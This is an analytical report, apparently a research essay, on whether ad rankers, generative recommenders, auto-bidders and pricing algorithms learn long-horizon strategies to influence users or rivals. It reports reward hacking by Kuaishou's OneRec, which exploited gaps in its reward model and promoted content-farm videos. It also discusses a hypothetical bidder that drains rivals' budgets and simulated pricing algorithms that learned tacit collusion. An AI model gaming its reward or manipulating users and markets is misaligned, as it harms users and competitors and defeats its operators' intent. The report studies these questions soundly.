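Meta uses GEM mostly to train the hundreds of smaller models that choose which ads people see. In knowledge distillation, a small model learns to match both GEM's predictions and the recorded outcomes. If a user ignored two ads, the recorded outcomes are the same, but GEM might have given one ad a 3% chance of a click and the other 0.1%, so its predictions contain much more information for the small model to learn from. Small models can also reuse GEM's internal descriptions of users and ads, or whole parts of its network. Some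 learn from GEM directly, while others learn from an intermediate model for their own area. GEM's predictions can be out of date by the time a small model uses them, so an adapter corrects them using the latest outcomes.

Capability creep is easier because Meta keeps training GEM online, and an improvement can spread to hundreds of small models that nobody has redesigned. An engineer who reviewed one of them would see a routine update.

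Meta also uses very large models when it serves ads. It describes a design in which a large model processes each person's history in advance and stores the result for a faster model to use. Meta's Adaptive Ranking Model, launched on Instagram in late 2025, can have around a trillion parameters. It processes the person's history once per request and shares the result among all the candidate ads, which keeps the response time to roughly a tenth of a second.

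Meta reports that GEM's training compute grew fourfold in 12 months, while its hardware utilisation doubled to between 20% and 25%. Utilisation is the share of the chips' theoretical maximum arithmetic that is used to train the model. Doubling it would double the compute, so the remaining factor of two presumably came from more chips, faster chips or longer runs. Meta doesn't disclose the total compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. For comparison, the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), from the video company Kuaishou, puts training utilisation at 4.6% for the company's older ranking model and about 40% for large language models.

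Meta has published three sets of business results:

| Change | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| GEM, second quarter of 2025 | Conversions up 5% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook Feed |
| Adaptive Ranking Model, since the fourth quarter of 2025 | Conversions up 3% and click-through rate up 5% for targeted users on Instagram |
| Sequence learning together with broader model changes, cumulative | Conversions up 6% on Instagram and 3% on Facebook; ad clicks up 3.5% on Facebook |

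These figures overlap, so they can't be added together. Meta also doesn't say how it measured them, or how many of the extra conversions the ads caused. An ad model can sometimes raise its conversion count by getting better at predicting who was about to buy anyway, while having little influence on anyone.

### Recommenders that generate their choices

In a conventional recommender, one model gathers candidates and then others rank them. A generative recommender instead produces a video's identifier one piece at a time, as a language model produces a sentence.

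Kuaishou's OneRec, for example, reads a user's history and generates the code of a video to show next. Kuaishou assigns these codes beforehand, based on each video's content and on which videos appeal to the same users. Each code has three parts, from coarse to fine, so two noodle recipes might share the first two parts and differ in the third. With 8,192 options for each part, there are about 550 billion possible codes, and some don't belong to any video. Early reinforcement learning made OneRec generate more of these invalid codes, until they were over half of its output. Adding a reward for valid codes raised the valid share to 95%.

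OneRec first learns to predict which video a user will watch. It then generates batches of candidates, and a separate reward model scores each one by how much the user is likely to value it, based on signals such as likes and viewing time. Training then makes OneRec more likely to generate high-scoring videos. In a week-long test on 5% of traffic, OneRec alone roughly matched Kuaishou's existing system on time spent in the app. When the reward model also picked the best of OneRec's candidates, time spent rose by 0.54% in the main app and 1.24% in a lighter version. Kuaishou regards 0.1% as a significant change. By mid-2025, OneRec handled about a quarter of requests in these feeds. *OneMall* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system for Kuaishou's shopping services, which also uses its ranking model as a source of reward.

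The OneRec report describes "slight reward hacking", which means raising the score without achieving what the score stands for. When the model trained on its own latest output instead of an older version's, its predicted viewing rate rose by 5.6%, but time spent in the app barely changed. Videos from viral content farms also became much more common unless staff filtered them out. Kuaishou reduced the reward for such videos once they passed a set share, and exposure to them fell by 9.59%. In both cases, a production system found unwanted ways to score well, but it did so by exploiting errors and gaps in its reward model, which doesn't require anticipating or changing anyone's behaviour.

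The next version relies more on users' real reactions. According to the *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), it compares how long a user played a video with how long they played others of similar length. Videos in the top quarter on this measure count as +1, videos the user explicitly disliked count as −1, and training ignores the rest.

Kuaishou tested whether it helped to train OneRec on users' reactions to its own recommendations as well as to the older system's. Both test versions used about the same amount of data. Compared with the first OneRec, the version trained without reactions to OneRec's own recommendations reduced video views in the main app by 0.9% and comments by 5.0%, while the version trained with them increased views by 0.7% and comments by 6.4%. The simplest explanation for how this feedback loop improved a live product is that training on these reactions corrected the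 model's mistakes. The test gives no reason to think the model had learned to change its users.

A larger OneRec would probably bring only modest gains on the same data. Increasing the model from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters cut the prediction error from 3.27 to 3.19, and the fitted curve levels off at 3.13 as the model grows.

YouTube's PLUM starts from Google's Gemini 1.5 language model. He et al. trained it further on viewing histories and text about videos, such as titles and captions, so it could connect the codes that represent videos with language. They then trained it to predict the next video a user would click on, favouring clicks that scored well on a handcrafted reward. PLUM now supplies candidate recommendations for both long videos and Shorts.

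PLUM recommended about 2.6 times as many different long videos as the older model, and 13 times as many different Shorts. People clicked on its long-video recommendations 42% more often. They watched each one for 28% less time but got through a larger share of it, which suggests that PLUM favoured shorter videos. Adding PLUM to the live system raised the number of engaged users by 0.07% for long videos and 0.28% for Shorts, compared with adding the same number of candidates from the older model.

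Starting from Gemini made a YouTube recommender only slightly more accurate in a test by He et al., who trained one version from Gemini and another from random parameters. After further training on YouTube data, the Gemini version had the correct video among its top ten predictions 28% of the time, compared with 27% for the other, so most of the benefit came from YouTube's own data. However, the Gemini version could still write text after that training, which a click predictor cannot do.

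X's recent ranking model has a similar connection to a language model. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported in January 2026 that X had adapted the transformer design of Grok-1, a language model from its sister company xAI. This doesn't imply that the ranking model also reused what Grok-1 had learned. A post on the blog helloai, *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, describes the code released in May 2026 as essentially one transformer with some supporting code, in place of the hundreds of handmade features in the 2023 version.

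The move to a transformer makes X's code shorter but not necessarily more revealing. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher quoted in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, notes that earlier releases directly showed special treatment of Elon Musk's posts. A preference that a transformer had picked up in training would not appear in the code. But X's staff still set the weights that turn the model's predictions into a ranking, so the change did not give the model a goal of its own.

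### Systems that count later rewards

YouTube was using reinforcement learning in its recommender years before PLUM. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes a model that chooses candidates from millions of videos. The more active a user is over the 4 to 10 hours after a recommendation, the more likely training makes that recommendation in future. The model can therefore favour a video that gets slightly less viewing itself if it tends to lead to more viewing over the following hours. In live tests, the method raised viewing time by a little under 1%.

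He et al. trace the model that PLUM was compared with back to this 2019 work. PLUM is larger and more accurate, but its reward is assigned to individual clicks and so has a shorter horizon than the 2019 model's.

Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, wanted a recommender that would bring people back over months, but waiting months for each reward would take too long. They searched the logs of a platform with billions of users for behaviour that predicted more frequent visits over the following five months. They then rewarded a reinforcement learning recommender for producing that behaviour, and live tests showed improvements. The recommender itself did not plan five months ahead. The researchers trained it on a short-term signal of a long-term result, much as Spotify did with its forecast of listening habits.

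Kuaishou has trained a recommendation system directly on user retention. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (2023), Cai, Liu and colleagues trained it to shorten the total time between a user's visits over many sessions. At each request, the system chooses how much weight to give other models' predictions when ranking videos. It might, for example, give more weight to predicted likes and less to predicted viewing time. Kuaishou launched the system fully after live tests showed better retention.

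This system has the longest horizon of the feeds described here, and its objective rewards it for changing what people do next. It could learn to accept a shorter session today in return for an earlier visit tomorrow. But it can adjust only a few weights, and it can't search for the one video that would form a habit in a particular person. The test results also don't show whether it makes this trade-off, because weights that simply produced a better feed would improve both today's session and tomorrow's return.

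Sequence models could make planning of this kind easier. Zhai and colleagues suggest that models trained on whole user histories could link long-term outcomes to individual recommendations, and they hope this would reduce clickbait. It would also help a recommender predict which posts change people's tastes in a profitable direction. Whether the recommender used those predictions to choose posts would depend on the reward it was trained to maximize.

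### Learned bidding

Advertisers increasingly leave bidding to software. An advertiser sets a daily budget and a goal, such as maximizing sales, and an auto-bidder sets the bid for each chance to show an ad. In a common design, one model estimates what each chance is worth, and a second model multiplies those estimates by a factor that it adjusts during the day according to the time and money left. The second model's reward is the total value of the ad slots it wins, and its horizon is usually one day.

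Planning matters because money spent in the morning isn't available in the evening. Suppose a bidder has $100 for the day and can buy up to 50 clicks at $2 each in the morning and up to 80 at $1 each in the evening. A short-sighted bidder spends everything in the morning and gets 50 clicks. A bidder that plans buys only 10 in the morning, saves $80 for the evening, and gets 90 in total.

Alibaba has tested a model that learns to manage a whole day's ad bidding. *Generative Auto-bidding via Conditional Diffusion Modeling* (Guo, Huo and colleagues, 2024) describes how it uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators, to produce a plausible course for the day's bidding, given the result the advertiser wants. In a live test, the value of goods sold rose by 2.81% and the return on advertising spending by 3.36%.

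An auto-bidder that saves money for the evening clearly passes the sacrifice test. It need not pass the other two, because evening prices would have been lower whatever it did. Like a household battery that charges when electricity is cheap, it takes advantage of low prices it did not cause.

A more strategic bidder would try to change those prices. In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a bidder can lose on purpose while raising the price its rival pays. If the rival runs out of money by the afternoon, the evening's ads become cheaper. To learn this tactic, a bidder would need training that included the rival's budget or reactions, and enough spending to affect the market. A rise in sales would not show whether the bidder had learned it, since ordinary budgeting also raises sales. The risk is probably greater when one platform runs the bidders for many competing advertisers,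 because a single update can then change bidding across a whole market.

### Better prediction or longer planning?

The table applies the three tests to what each system's training rewards. "Possible" means the training would reward the behaviour, not that anyone has observed it.

| System | Horizon | Reaction | Sacrifice | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | One ad | No | No | Not rewarded |
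| PLUM | One click | No | No | Not rewarded |
| OneRec-V2 | One video | No | No | Not rewarded |
| YouTube's 2019 recommender | 4–10 hours | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Kuaishou's retention system | Many sessions | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Alibaba's auto-bidder | About a day | Not shown | Yes | Not shown |

OneRec-V2 uses reinforcement learning and trains on reactions to its own choices, but its entries reflect that each video is rewarded separately. Training gives no extra reward if a video also makes tomorrow's recommendations more successful. The outer loop described earlier could still reward such effects in any of these systems, because companies choose between versions by measures such as time spent in the app.

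Generative recommenders can choose from a wider range of actions. PLUM can recommend far more of YouTube's catalogue than its predecessor could, and OneRec replaces several stages where separate models or hand-written rules used to affect the result. This wider choice would give a system with a long horizon more ways to influence people, though it doesn't create a strategy.

So far, companies have mostly kept large scale and long planning horizons in separate systems, but Meta's plans would bring them closer together. Meta wants GEM to capture "long-term value" as well as clicks and conversions, and to lead to a single model that ranks both ordinary posts and ads. Such a model could learn that showing fewer ads today keeps people scrolling tomorrow, a trade-off that a model limited to ads cannot make. Meta says it is also working on updating the weights of its ad-serving models almost instantly.

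## What has changed in the behaviour of feeds and ad delivery, and why?

Since 2018, journalists and researchers have documented marked changes in what large platforms show people, and some patterns that the platforms' operators had not openly asked for. The table lists six cases and the most likely cause of each, from the four described earlier: new data, better prediction, an objective that people set or changed, and a learned strategy.

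| Case | Most likely cause | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018: posts that provoke comments and reshares do better | People changed the objective | Very high |
| Facebook, 2021–2024: news gets far fewer reactions | People changed the ranking policy | High |
| YouTube, 2019: fewer recommendations of borderline videos | People changed the ranking rules | High for the cause, lower for the size |
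| X, 2023–2024: more political hostility than users say they want | People chose an objective that rewards engagement | Moderate |
| Facebook, 2019: job and housing ads reach skewed audiences | Prediction, combined with auction prices | High |
| Meta, 2024: people who click on scam ads see more of them | New data about each user | Fairly high |

Each of these cases can be explained without a learned strategy. Such a strategy may still have been present, and outsiders have so far had no good way to rule that out.

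### Facebook's two changes of policy

Mosseri (2018), then head of Facebook's News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that the feed would favour posts likely to start conversations. Users would see more from friends and family and less from publishers and businesses. The company called its new measure "meaningful social interactions".

Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, use internal documents to describe the measure. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. According to Metz (2021), in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a comment counted as significant if it had at least five different words or symbols, so a hostile comment could score as much as a friendly one. Interactions between strangers earned 0.3 times as many points, but a significant comment between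 strangers still earned nine.

Staff put the first version together in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 users about which interactions they valued, and used experiments to estimate how many more posts people would write if they received extra likes or comments. Facebook was worried that users were posting and commenting less. It was Facebook's employees who did the planning in this case, when they chose the weights, and some of it concerned how users would behave later.

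Publishers and politicians then adapted. In an internal report that Hagey and Horwitz obtained, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%. Parties in Spain told the company that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. These parties were describing their own behaviour and had an interest in blaming Facebook, but similar complaints came from Taiwan and India, and Facebook's own data scientists largely agreed.

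One part of the formula comes closer to meeting the tests for a strategic capability. It ranked a post higher if the system predicted that people further down a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. The feed could therefore pass over a post the viewer would have liked more in favour of one likely to draw later reactions from others, which resembles both reaction and sacrifice. But staff had written this term into the formula, so it was not a learned strategy. In spring 2020 they reduced its effect on civic and health posts, after early tests showed that doing so limited the spread of false content.

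The evidence that the feed's behaviour changed because its objective changed is about as strong as it could be, because the documents record who changed the weights, when and why. Staff also kept changing the weights. Metz reports that the weight of the "angry" reaction fell from five points to 1.5, and that in 2020 the company planned to cut it to zero, after employees discussed with the communications team whether 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

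The change's effect on politics on the platform is less certain. *Analyzing News Engagement on Facebook* (2024) offers a plausible mechanism. Comments are concentrated on news from the political extremes, so giving comments more weight makes that news more visible. In *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026) collected the pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed, and analysed 193 million posts from a sample of those pages and groups. They conclude that the 2018 change sharply raised the political share of this material by displacing non-political posts. However, their data show what pages published, not what the feed displayed. Some of the effect could come from non-political pages posting less once fewer people saw their posts.

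The effects of Facebook's later policy of showing less news are clearer. Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, compared 40 American news organisations with 21 non-news pages, such as those of Walmart and the NFL. Between 2021 and 2024, reactions to news posts fell by about 78%, while reactions to the other pages rose by about 78%. The news organisations had not posted less, and Facebook had not lost users. When Meta ended the policy in January 2025, reactions to news began to recover.

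A learned strategy is very unlikely to have caused the decline in reactions, because the decline began after Meta announced that it would show less civic content, affected the content Meta had named, and reversed when Meta dropped the policy. Retraining may have deepened the fall, since a ranker trained on fewer reactions to news will learn to predict fewer. Reactions are also only a proxy for how many people saw a post.

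### YouTube before and after 2019

YouTube has changed its recommender's objective several times. It added watch time in 2012, having found that people often clicked on videos they didn't go on to watch, and later added likes, dislikes and surveys. YouTube's 2019 post *Continuing our work to improve recommendations on YouTube* mentions hundreds of changes to recommendations in the previous year. In 2019 the company also set out to recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules without doing so. YouTube later reported that this led to a 70% drop in the time Americans spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to.

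The 70% is the company's own figure. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) set out to check its promises from outside in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*. They trained a classifier to recognise conspiracy videos and spent a year emulating the "watch next" recommendations on more than a thousand popular informational channels. This method can measure how often YouTube promotes a kind of video, but it can't show whether a change came from a new rule, a better model or a different supply of videos.

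The largest experiment on whether such recommendations change minds used an imitation of YouTube. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four studies with 8,883 participants in total. In three of them, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from recommendations based on YouTube's own. Half the participants got a balanced list, with two videos from each side, and the rest got a slanted list, with three videos that agreed with the one they had just watched and one that didn't.

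The slanted list changed what people watched but hardly changed their opinions. Liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often, and conservatives chose them 12 points less often. On an opinion scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), nearly all the effects were indistinguishable from zero, although the studies could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04. Both exceptions were in one study of the minimum wage, where conservatives moved 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video moved 0.05. In a fourth study, some people saw increasingly extreme videos in a fixed order, and this didn't produce the feared radicalisation either.

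Liu and colleagues also analysed transcripts of the videos and found that YouTube's real recommendations did not become steadily more extreme. The recommendations after very extreme videos tended to be slightly milder. But they collected their data after the 2019 changes, so an earlier version of the recommender could have behaved differently.

This is good evidence against the claim that YouTube's recommendations quickly radicalise large numbers of people. It is only indirect evidence about whether recommenders learn to influence people, because the researchers built the slanted list themselves. They tested whether people are easy to influence, which is a premise of Russell's argument about predictable users.

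### What X's feed promotes

Twitter let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so researchers could compare the two. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed, and the researchers retrieved the ten latest tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants then rated the two sets mixed together in random order.

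The results are in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely ratings vary. Compared with the chronological tweets, the ranked tweets expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD), and left readers with a worse opinion of that side (0.17 SD). Participants liked the ranked tweets slightly more overall (0.06 SD) but liked the ranked political tweets less (0.18 SD). The ranker evidently selected political tweets that people respond to but would rather not see.

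Ranking by what people say they want would also cause problems. When Milli and colleagues reordered the same tweets by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility fell, mostly because tweets from the other side disappeared, along with attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common as before.

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggest how such a gap could arise. They asked 715 American users about their values in autumn 2024, then used a language model to label the values expressed in posts in their feeds. They measured agreement by rank correlation, which runs from −1 for opposite orderings to 1 for identical ones. Posts from accounts that users followed matched their values moderately well (0.30). The values the ranking amplified were slightly opposed to users'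 own (−0.15), more so for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

Epstein and colleagues propose that replies explain this finding. People tend to like and repost what they agree with, but often reply in order to argue, and X's formula weighted replies far more heavily than likes. If a Democrat argues with a post, the ranker predicts more replies to similar posts and shows more of them, which prompts more arguments. This feedback loop would not require planning, because the ranker would favour each post for the replies it is likely to get now. Epstein and colleagues stress that they haven't tested the mechanism. Their data on personal engagement are also sparse, covering 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. Less than 7% of these were replies.

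X cut the relative weight of replies in August 2026, which allows a partial test of this explanation. If it is right, the mismatch with users' values should have shrunk since then, particularly for Democrats. If the mismatch has stayed the same, another cause becomes more likely. Researchers would still have to account for X's other changes since then.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that X's feed has lasting effects, in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement by 0.14 SD and moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. For example, it made them 5.5 percentage points more likely to call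 the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not move back towards liberal positions. Neither switch had a significant effect on party loyalty or hostility between the parties.

The researchers trace this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed showed posts by political activists 27% more often than the chronological feed did, and posts by news organisations 58% less often. People who switched to the ranked feed started following conservative activists, and would still see those activists' posts if they switched back. After seven weeks, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

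This deployed system therefore changes its own future inputs, because the accounts a person follows help determine which posts the ranker can choose from. It is a field example of auto-induced distributional shift, which the earlier simulations only assumed. It doesn't meet the influence test, because the experiment doesn't show that the new follows themselves raised engagement, or that training favoured certain posts because people would follow their authors. The key comparison also relies on the 1,206 participants who had chosen the chronological feed beforehand, and they may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

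The cause of the conservative tilt is not settled. Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier work that found a tilt towards right-wing posts when Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, six years before Elon Musk bought the company, so his ownership may not explain it. The weights, the supply of posts and users' own reactions could all contribute. The "moderate" confidence in the table therefore applies to the anger and hostility, which the choice of engagement as the objective explains fairly directly, and not to the political tilt.

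### Would hostility be worth a ranker's while?

Training would push a ranker to make people hostile only if hostility raised its score. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They wrote a browser extension that reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people during the 2024 US election campaign. It left the feeds unchanged for three days, then spent a week either lowering or raising posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes.

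People who saw about 91% fewer of these hostile political posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale of 0 to 100, while those who saw 23% more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Each shift is about as large as the change in the United States over about three years. Seeing fewer or more of the posts didn't significantly affect how long people spent on X, how often they visited, or how much they liked and reposted. Hostile political posts also got no more engagement than moderate political ones.

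In this experiment, making users more hostile raised engagement little or not at all. That counts against the idea that a ranker would learn to make users hostile in order to increase it, although a platform with hundreds of millions of users could detect a far smaller gain than a study of 1,256 people. The result is also compatible with a feed that spreads hostility as a side effect of promoting political posts, which get more engagement than other posts. About a third of the political posts these participants saw were hostile.

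### Ads that find their own audience

Advertisers choose whom an ad may reach, and the platform then decides who within that group sees it. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019) tested this second step on Facebook by running ads, including some for jobs and housing, with very broad targeting. The ads still reached skewed audiences. The advertiser's budget contributed to the skew, as did Facebook's predictions, based on the ad's content, about who would find it relevant.

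The predicted click rate and the advertiser's bid can both affect who sees an ad, as an example with invented numbers shows. An employer offers $1 per click for a job ad, and the model predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. Showing the ad is then worth 2 cents for a man and 1 cent for a woman. If the competing ads are worth 1.5 cents for everyone, the job ad wins every auction for men and loses every auction for women, so only men see it even though the predicted click rates differ only twofold. An employer who offered $2 per click would reach both men and women.

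Retraining may preserve the pattern because women who never see the ad can't click on it. If the model has underestimated how often women would click, it gets little new data to correct the estimate, much as LEAP gets little data about hardware it avoids.

The model fails the reaction and sacrifice tests, like any other click predictor, although this result might look like a learned strategy because it could arise without anyone at Facebook or the employer intending it. The case shows that a system without any strategic capability can produce serious and possibly unlawful effects that no one specified.

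Scam advertising is a similar case with more human involvement. Reuters' *Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads* (2025) cited internal documents in which Meta projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta called that estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said the true figure was much lower. The news site Indicator noted that Meta did not disclose the true figure. Meta also said that user reports of scam ads had fallen by more than half.

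Reuters reporters Horwitz and Tham found in the documents that a person who clicks on a scam ad tends to be shown more of them, because Meta tailors ads to past behaviour. An ordinary click model would be expected to do this. A click on a fake investment scheme is a training example like any other, so the model raises its estimate of how likely that person is to click on similar ads, and those ads win more auctions for that person. In effect, the system finds people who are susceptible to fraud from their past clicks alone, without having to make anyone more gullible.

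Meta's staff determined how many scam ads the model could show. According to Horwitz and Tham, the company banned an advertiser only if its software was at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged likely scammers below that threshold higher prices to deter them. With a lower threshold, the same click model would have had fewer scams to deliver. The size of the effect is the main uncertainty, because the published reporting describes the loop but doesn't measure how many more scam ads people see after clicking one.

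### Slow influence and short experiments

The experiments on X and YouTube ranged in length from a single session, which averaged 23 minutes in the YouTube studies, to seven weeks. They could all miss the effects of a recommender that changed people gradually. Suppose recommendations moved viewers by 0.001 a week on the scale that Liu and colleagues used. The change would be undetectable in a single session, but over a year it would add up to about 0.05, which their studies could have detected if it had happened in one session.

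We also can't assume that short-term effects keep accumulating. Piccardi and colleagues found that people warmed to the other party by 2.1 degrees in one week. At that rate, they would warm by about 110 degrees in a year, which is more than the entire 100-degree scale. The effect must level off or fade at some point, and in that experiment the changes in anger and sadness were no longer detectable in the survey afterwards. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that deeper attitudes such as party identity may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

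Most participants in feed experiments have used ranked feeds for years before the study begins. Turning the ranking off for a few weeks doesn't give them the follows, habits and opinions they would have had without it. Gauthier and colleagues think this may explain why a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election found no political effect from switching users to a chronological feed.

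Even longer experiments could miss how feeds influence the people who write posts. After Facebook's 2018 change, a Polish voter with a chronological feed would still have seen the parties' angrier posts, so comparing voters with different feeds misses this effect because it reaches both groups. Milli and colleagues note that the chronological feed in their own audit already contains some of the ranking's effects if users have learned to write what the ranking rewards. Measuring these effects would require keeping whole communities on an older system long enough for their writers to adapt to it.

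### How much do people's choices explain?

An outside audit of a feed typically records which posts appear and compares them with a baseline. This can show that angry posts have become more common, but not why. Staff may have raised the weight on comments, the model may have become better at predicting comments, or it may have learned that people who get into an argument tend to return the next day.

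Only the last of these would be a learned strategy, because only then would the feed sometimes show a post that it predicted would do worse in the short term. An auditor can't check this because the predictions stay on the company's servers. The feed's objective also changes too often to allow a clean comparison. Talaga and colleagues counted 399 policy announcements by Facebook and Meta between 2016 and 2025, and the cut in the weight given to the "angry" reaction became public only through leaked documents.

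The sceptical view is that people's choices of metric explain most of what feeds do, so there is no need to hypothesise these strategies. The evidence above supports this view well. Wherever internal documents or public announcements exist, they show employees changing weights, rules and thresholds shortly before the feed's behaviour changed. When Meta reversed its policy on news, the feed's treatment of news reversed too. The clearest strategists in the record are people, namely Facebook's staff, who chose weights for their effect on later posting, and party officials who learned to attack their opponents. Researchers who directly tested whether hostility benefits the platform found no detectable gain.

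The question remains open, partly because the evidence favours human causes. Employees' decisions leave memos and announcements behind, some of which leak, but these documents are unlikely to reveal any strategy a model learned in training without employees' knowledge.

A system can also acquire such behaviour through human choices. In 2020, Facebook's integrity team proposed removing the boost for posts likely to travel down long chains of reshares. According to a memo that Hagey and Horwitz quote, Mark Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it reduced engagement much on the company's main measure. His decision played the same role as the copying rule in the outer loop of the earlier simulations. The sceptic is right that people were responsible, because they made every decision, but they could still have selected for an influence on users that none of them had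 in mind.

The audits have also largely missed the systems most likely to plan, such as YouTube's 2019 recommender and Kuaishou's retention system. No experiment described here tested whether either system gives up a view now to gain more later.

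## Have pricing algorithms learned to collude?

Pricing algorithms have learned to collude in simulations. They may also have done so at German petrol stations, where profit margins rose after competing stations apparently adopted pricing software. Pricing is an unusually good place to look for learned strategies because economists know fairly precisely what collusion should look like. In a simulation, they can force one algorithm to cut its price and watch how the other responds. The studies of feeds have no equivalent test.

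### How sellers can collude without an agreement

In tacit collusion, sellers keep prices at profitable levels by adapting to one another, without an agreement. Suppose two petrol stations each earn $1,000 a day if both charge a high price and $600 if both charge a low one. A station that undercuts a high-priced rival earns $1,500 that day. If the rival never reacted, undercutting would always be more profitable.

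Now suppose that any price cut leads both stations to charge the low price for the next two days and then return to the high one. Undercutting then earns 1,500 + 600 + 600 = $2,700 over three days, compared with $3,000 for keeping the high price. A single day of punishment would be too short, because undercutting would earn $2,100 over two days instead of $2,000. Even two days wouldn't deter a station that puts too little value on later profits, which here means a daily discount factor γ below about 0.72.

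Two algorithms that learned this pattern would pass all three tests for a strategic capability. Each would account for its rival's response, give up the quick gain from undercutting, and keep the rival's price high by being ready to retaliate.

High prices alone don't show that pricing algorithms have learned to collude, since the sellers may not have noticed that undercutting is profitable. A price cut in response to a rival's cut isn't conclusive either, because sellers in most competitive markets match cuts when that is their most profitable response. Dorner (2021), in *Algorithmic collusion*, distinguishes this from punishment that costs the punisher money in the short term.

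### Two algorithms in a simulated market

The best-known demonstration is *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). In each period, two algorithms each set the price of a product that costs 1 to make. Buyers choose one of the products or neither, and a lower price attracts more of them. The competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more that period by changing its own price, is about 1.47. A monopolist selling both products would charge about 1.9. Each algorithm picks from 15 prices spanning slightly more than this range, and its memory holds only the two prices from the previous period.

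Both algorithms use Q-learning. Each keeps a table that estimates its total future profit for every combination of last period's prices, *s*, and the price it could charge now, *p*. With 225 possible pairs of past prices and 15 possible new ones, the table has 3,375 entries. After each period, the algorithm updates the one entry it has just tried:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, p) + α · [ π + γ · max Q(s′, p′) ]

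Here π is the profit the algorithm has just earned, *s′* is the new pair of prices, and the last term is the highest estimate in the table for those prices. In the researchers' main experiment, the learning rate α is 0.15 and γ is 0.95. Suppose an entry stands at 5.00, the algorithm earns 0.30, and the highest entry for the new prices is 5.20. The profit plus γ times that highest entry is 0.30 + 0.95 × 5.20 = 5.24, so the original entry rises to 0.85 × 5.00 + 0.15 × 5.24, or about 5.04.

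The algorithms start by choosing prices at random and do so less and less often. They have no information about demand or about each other, and they can communicate only through their prices. A session ends once neither algorithm's strategy has changed for 100,000 periods.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

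A gain of 0 means competition and 1 means perfect collusion. The gain averaged 0.85 across 1,000 sessions of the main experiment, and was between 0.70 and 0.90 with other learning rates and amounts of exploration. It fell to 0.64 with three sellers, 0.56 with four, and just under 0.60 when one seller entered and left the market at random.

To find out why prices stayed high, the researchers forced one algorithm to undercut the other for a single period, then let it return to its own strategy. The other algorithm cut its price in the next period, and both then gradually returned to their old prices, usually within five to seven periods. From a starting price of 1.78, for example, the other algorithm dropped to about 1.54 whether the forced cut was large or small. This punishment made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases and typically cost the undercutter 3% to 4% of its discounted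 profits.

Two details make it hard to explain this as prices simply drifting back to their stable level. After one algorithm was forced to make a small price cut, both algorithms went below that reduced price. The algorithm that had undercut also lowered its price again as soon as it regained control, although its rival's last price was still high, evidently because its learned strategy accounted for the coming punishment.

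The high prices also mostly disappeared when punishment was of no use to the algorithms. With γ at 0.35, the profit gain fell to 0.16, and the coarse list of prices could account for up to 0.12 of that. Algorithms with no memory of past prices, which therefore couldn't punish a rival, also made only modest gains. The algorithms learned a strategy in the full sense, but they did so in a very simple market, where demand was stable and they only had to learn how to price against one rival.

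### High prices without punishment

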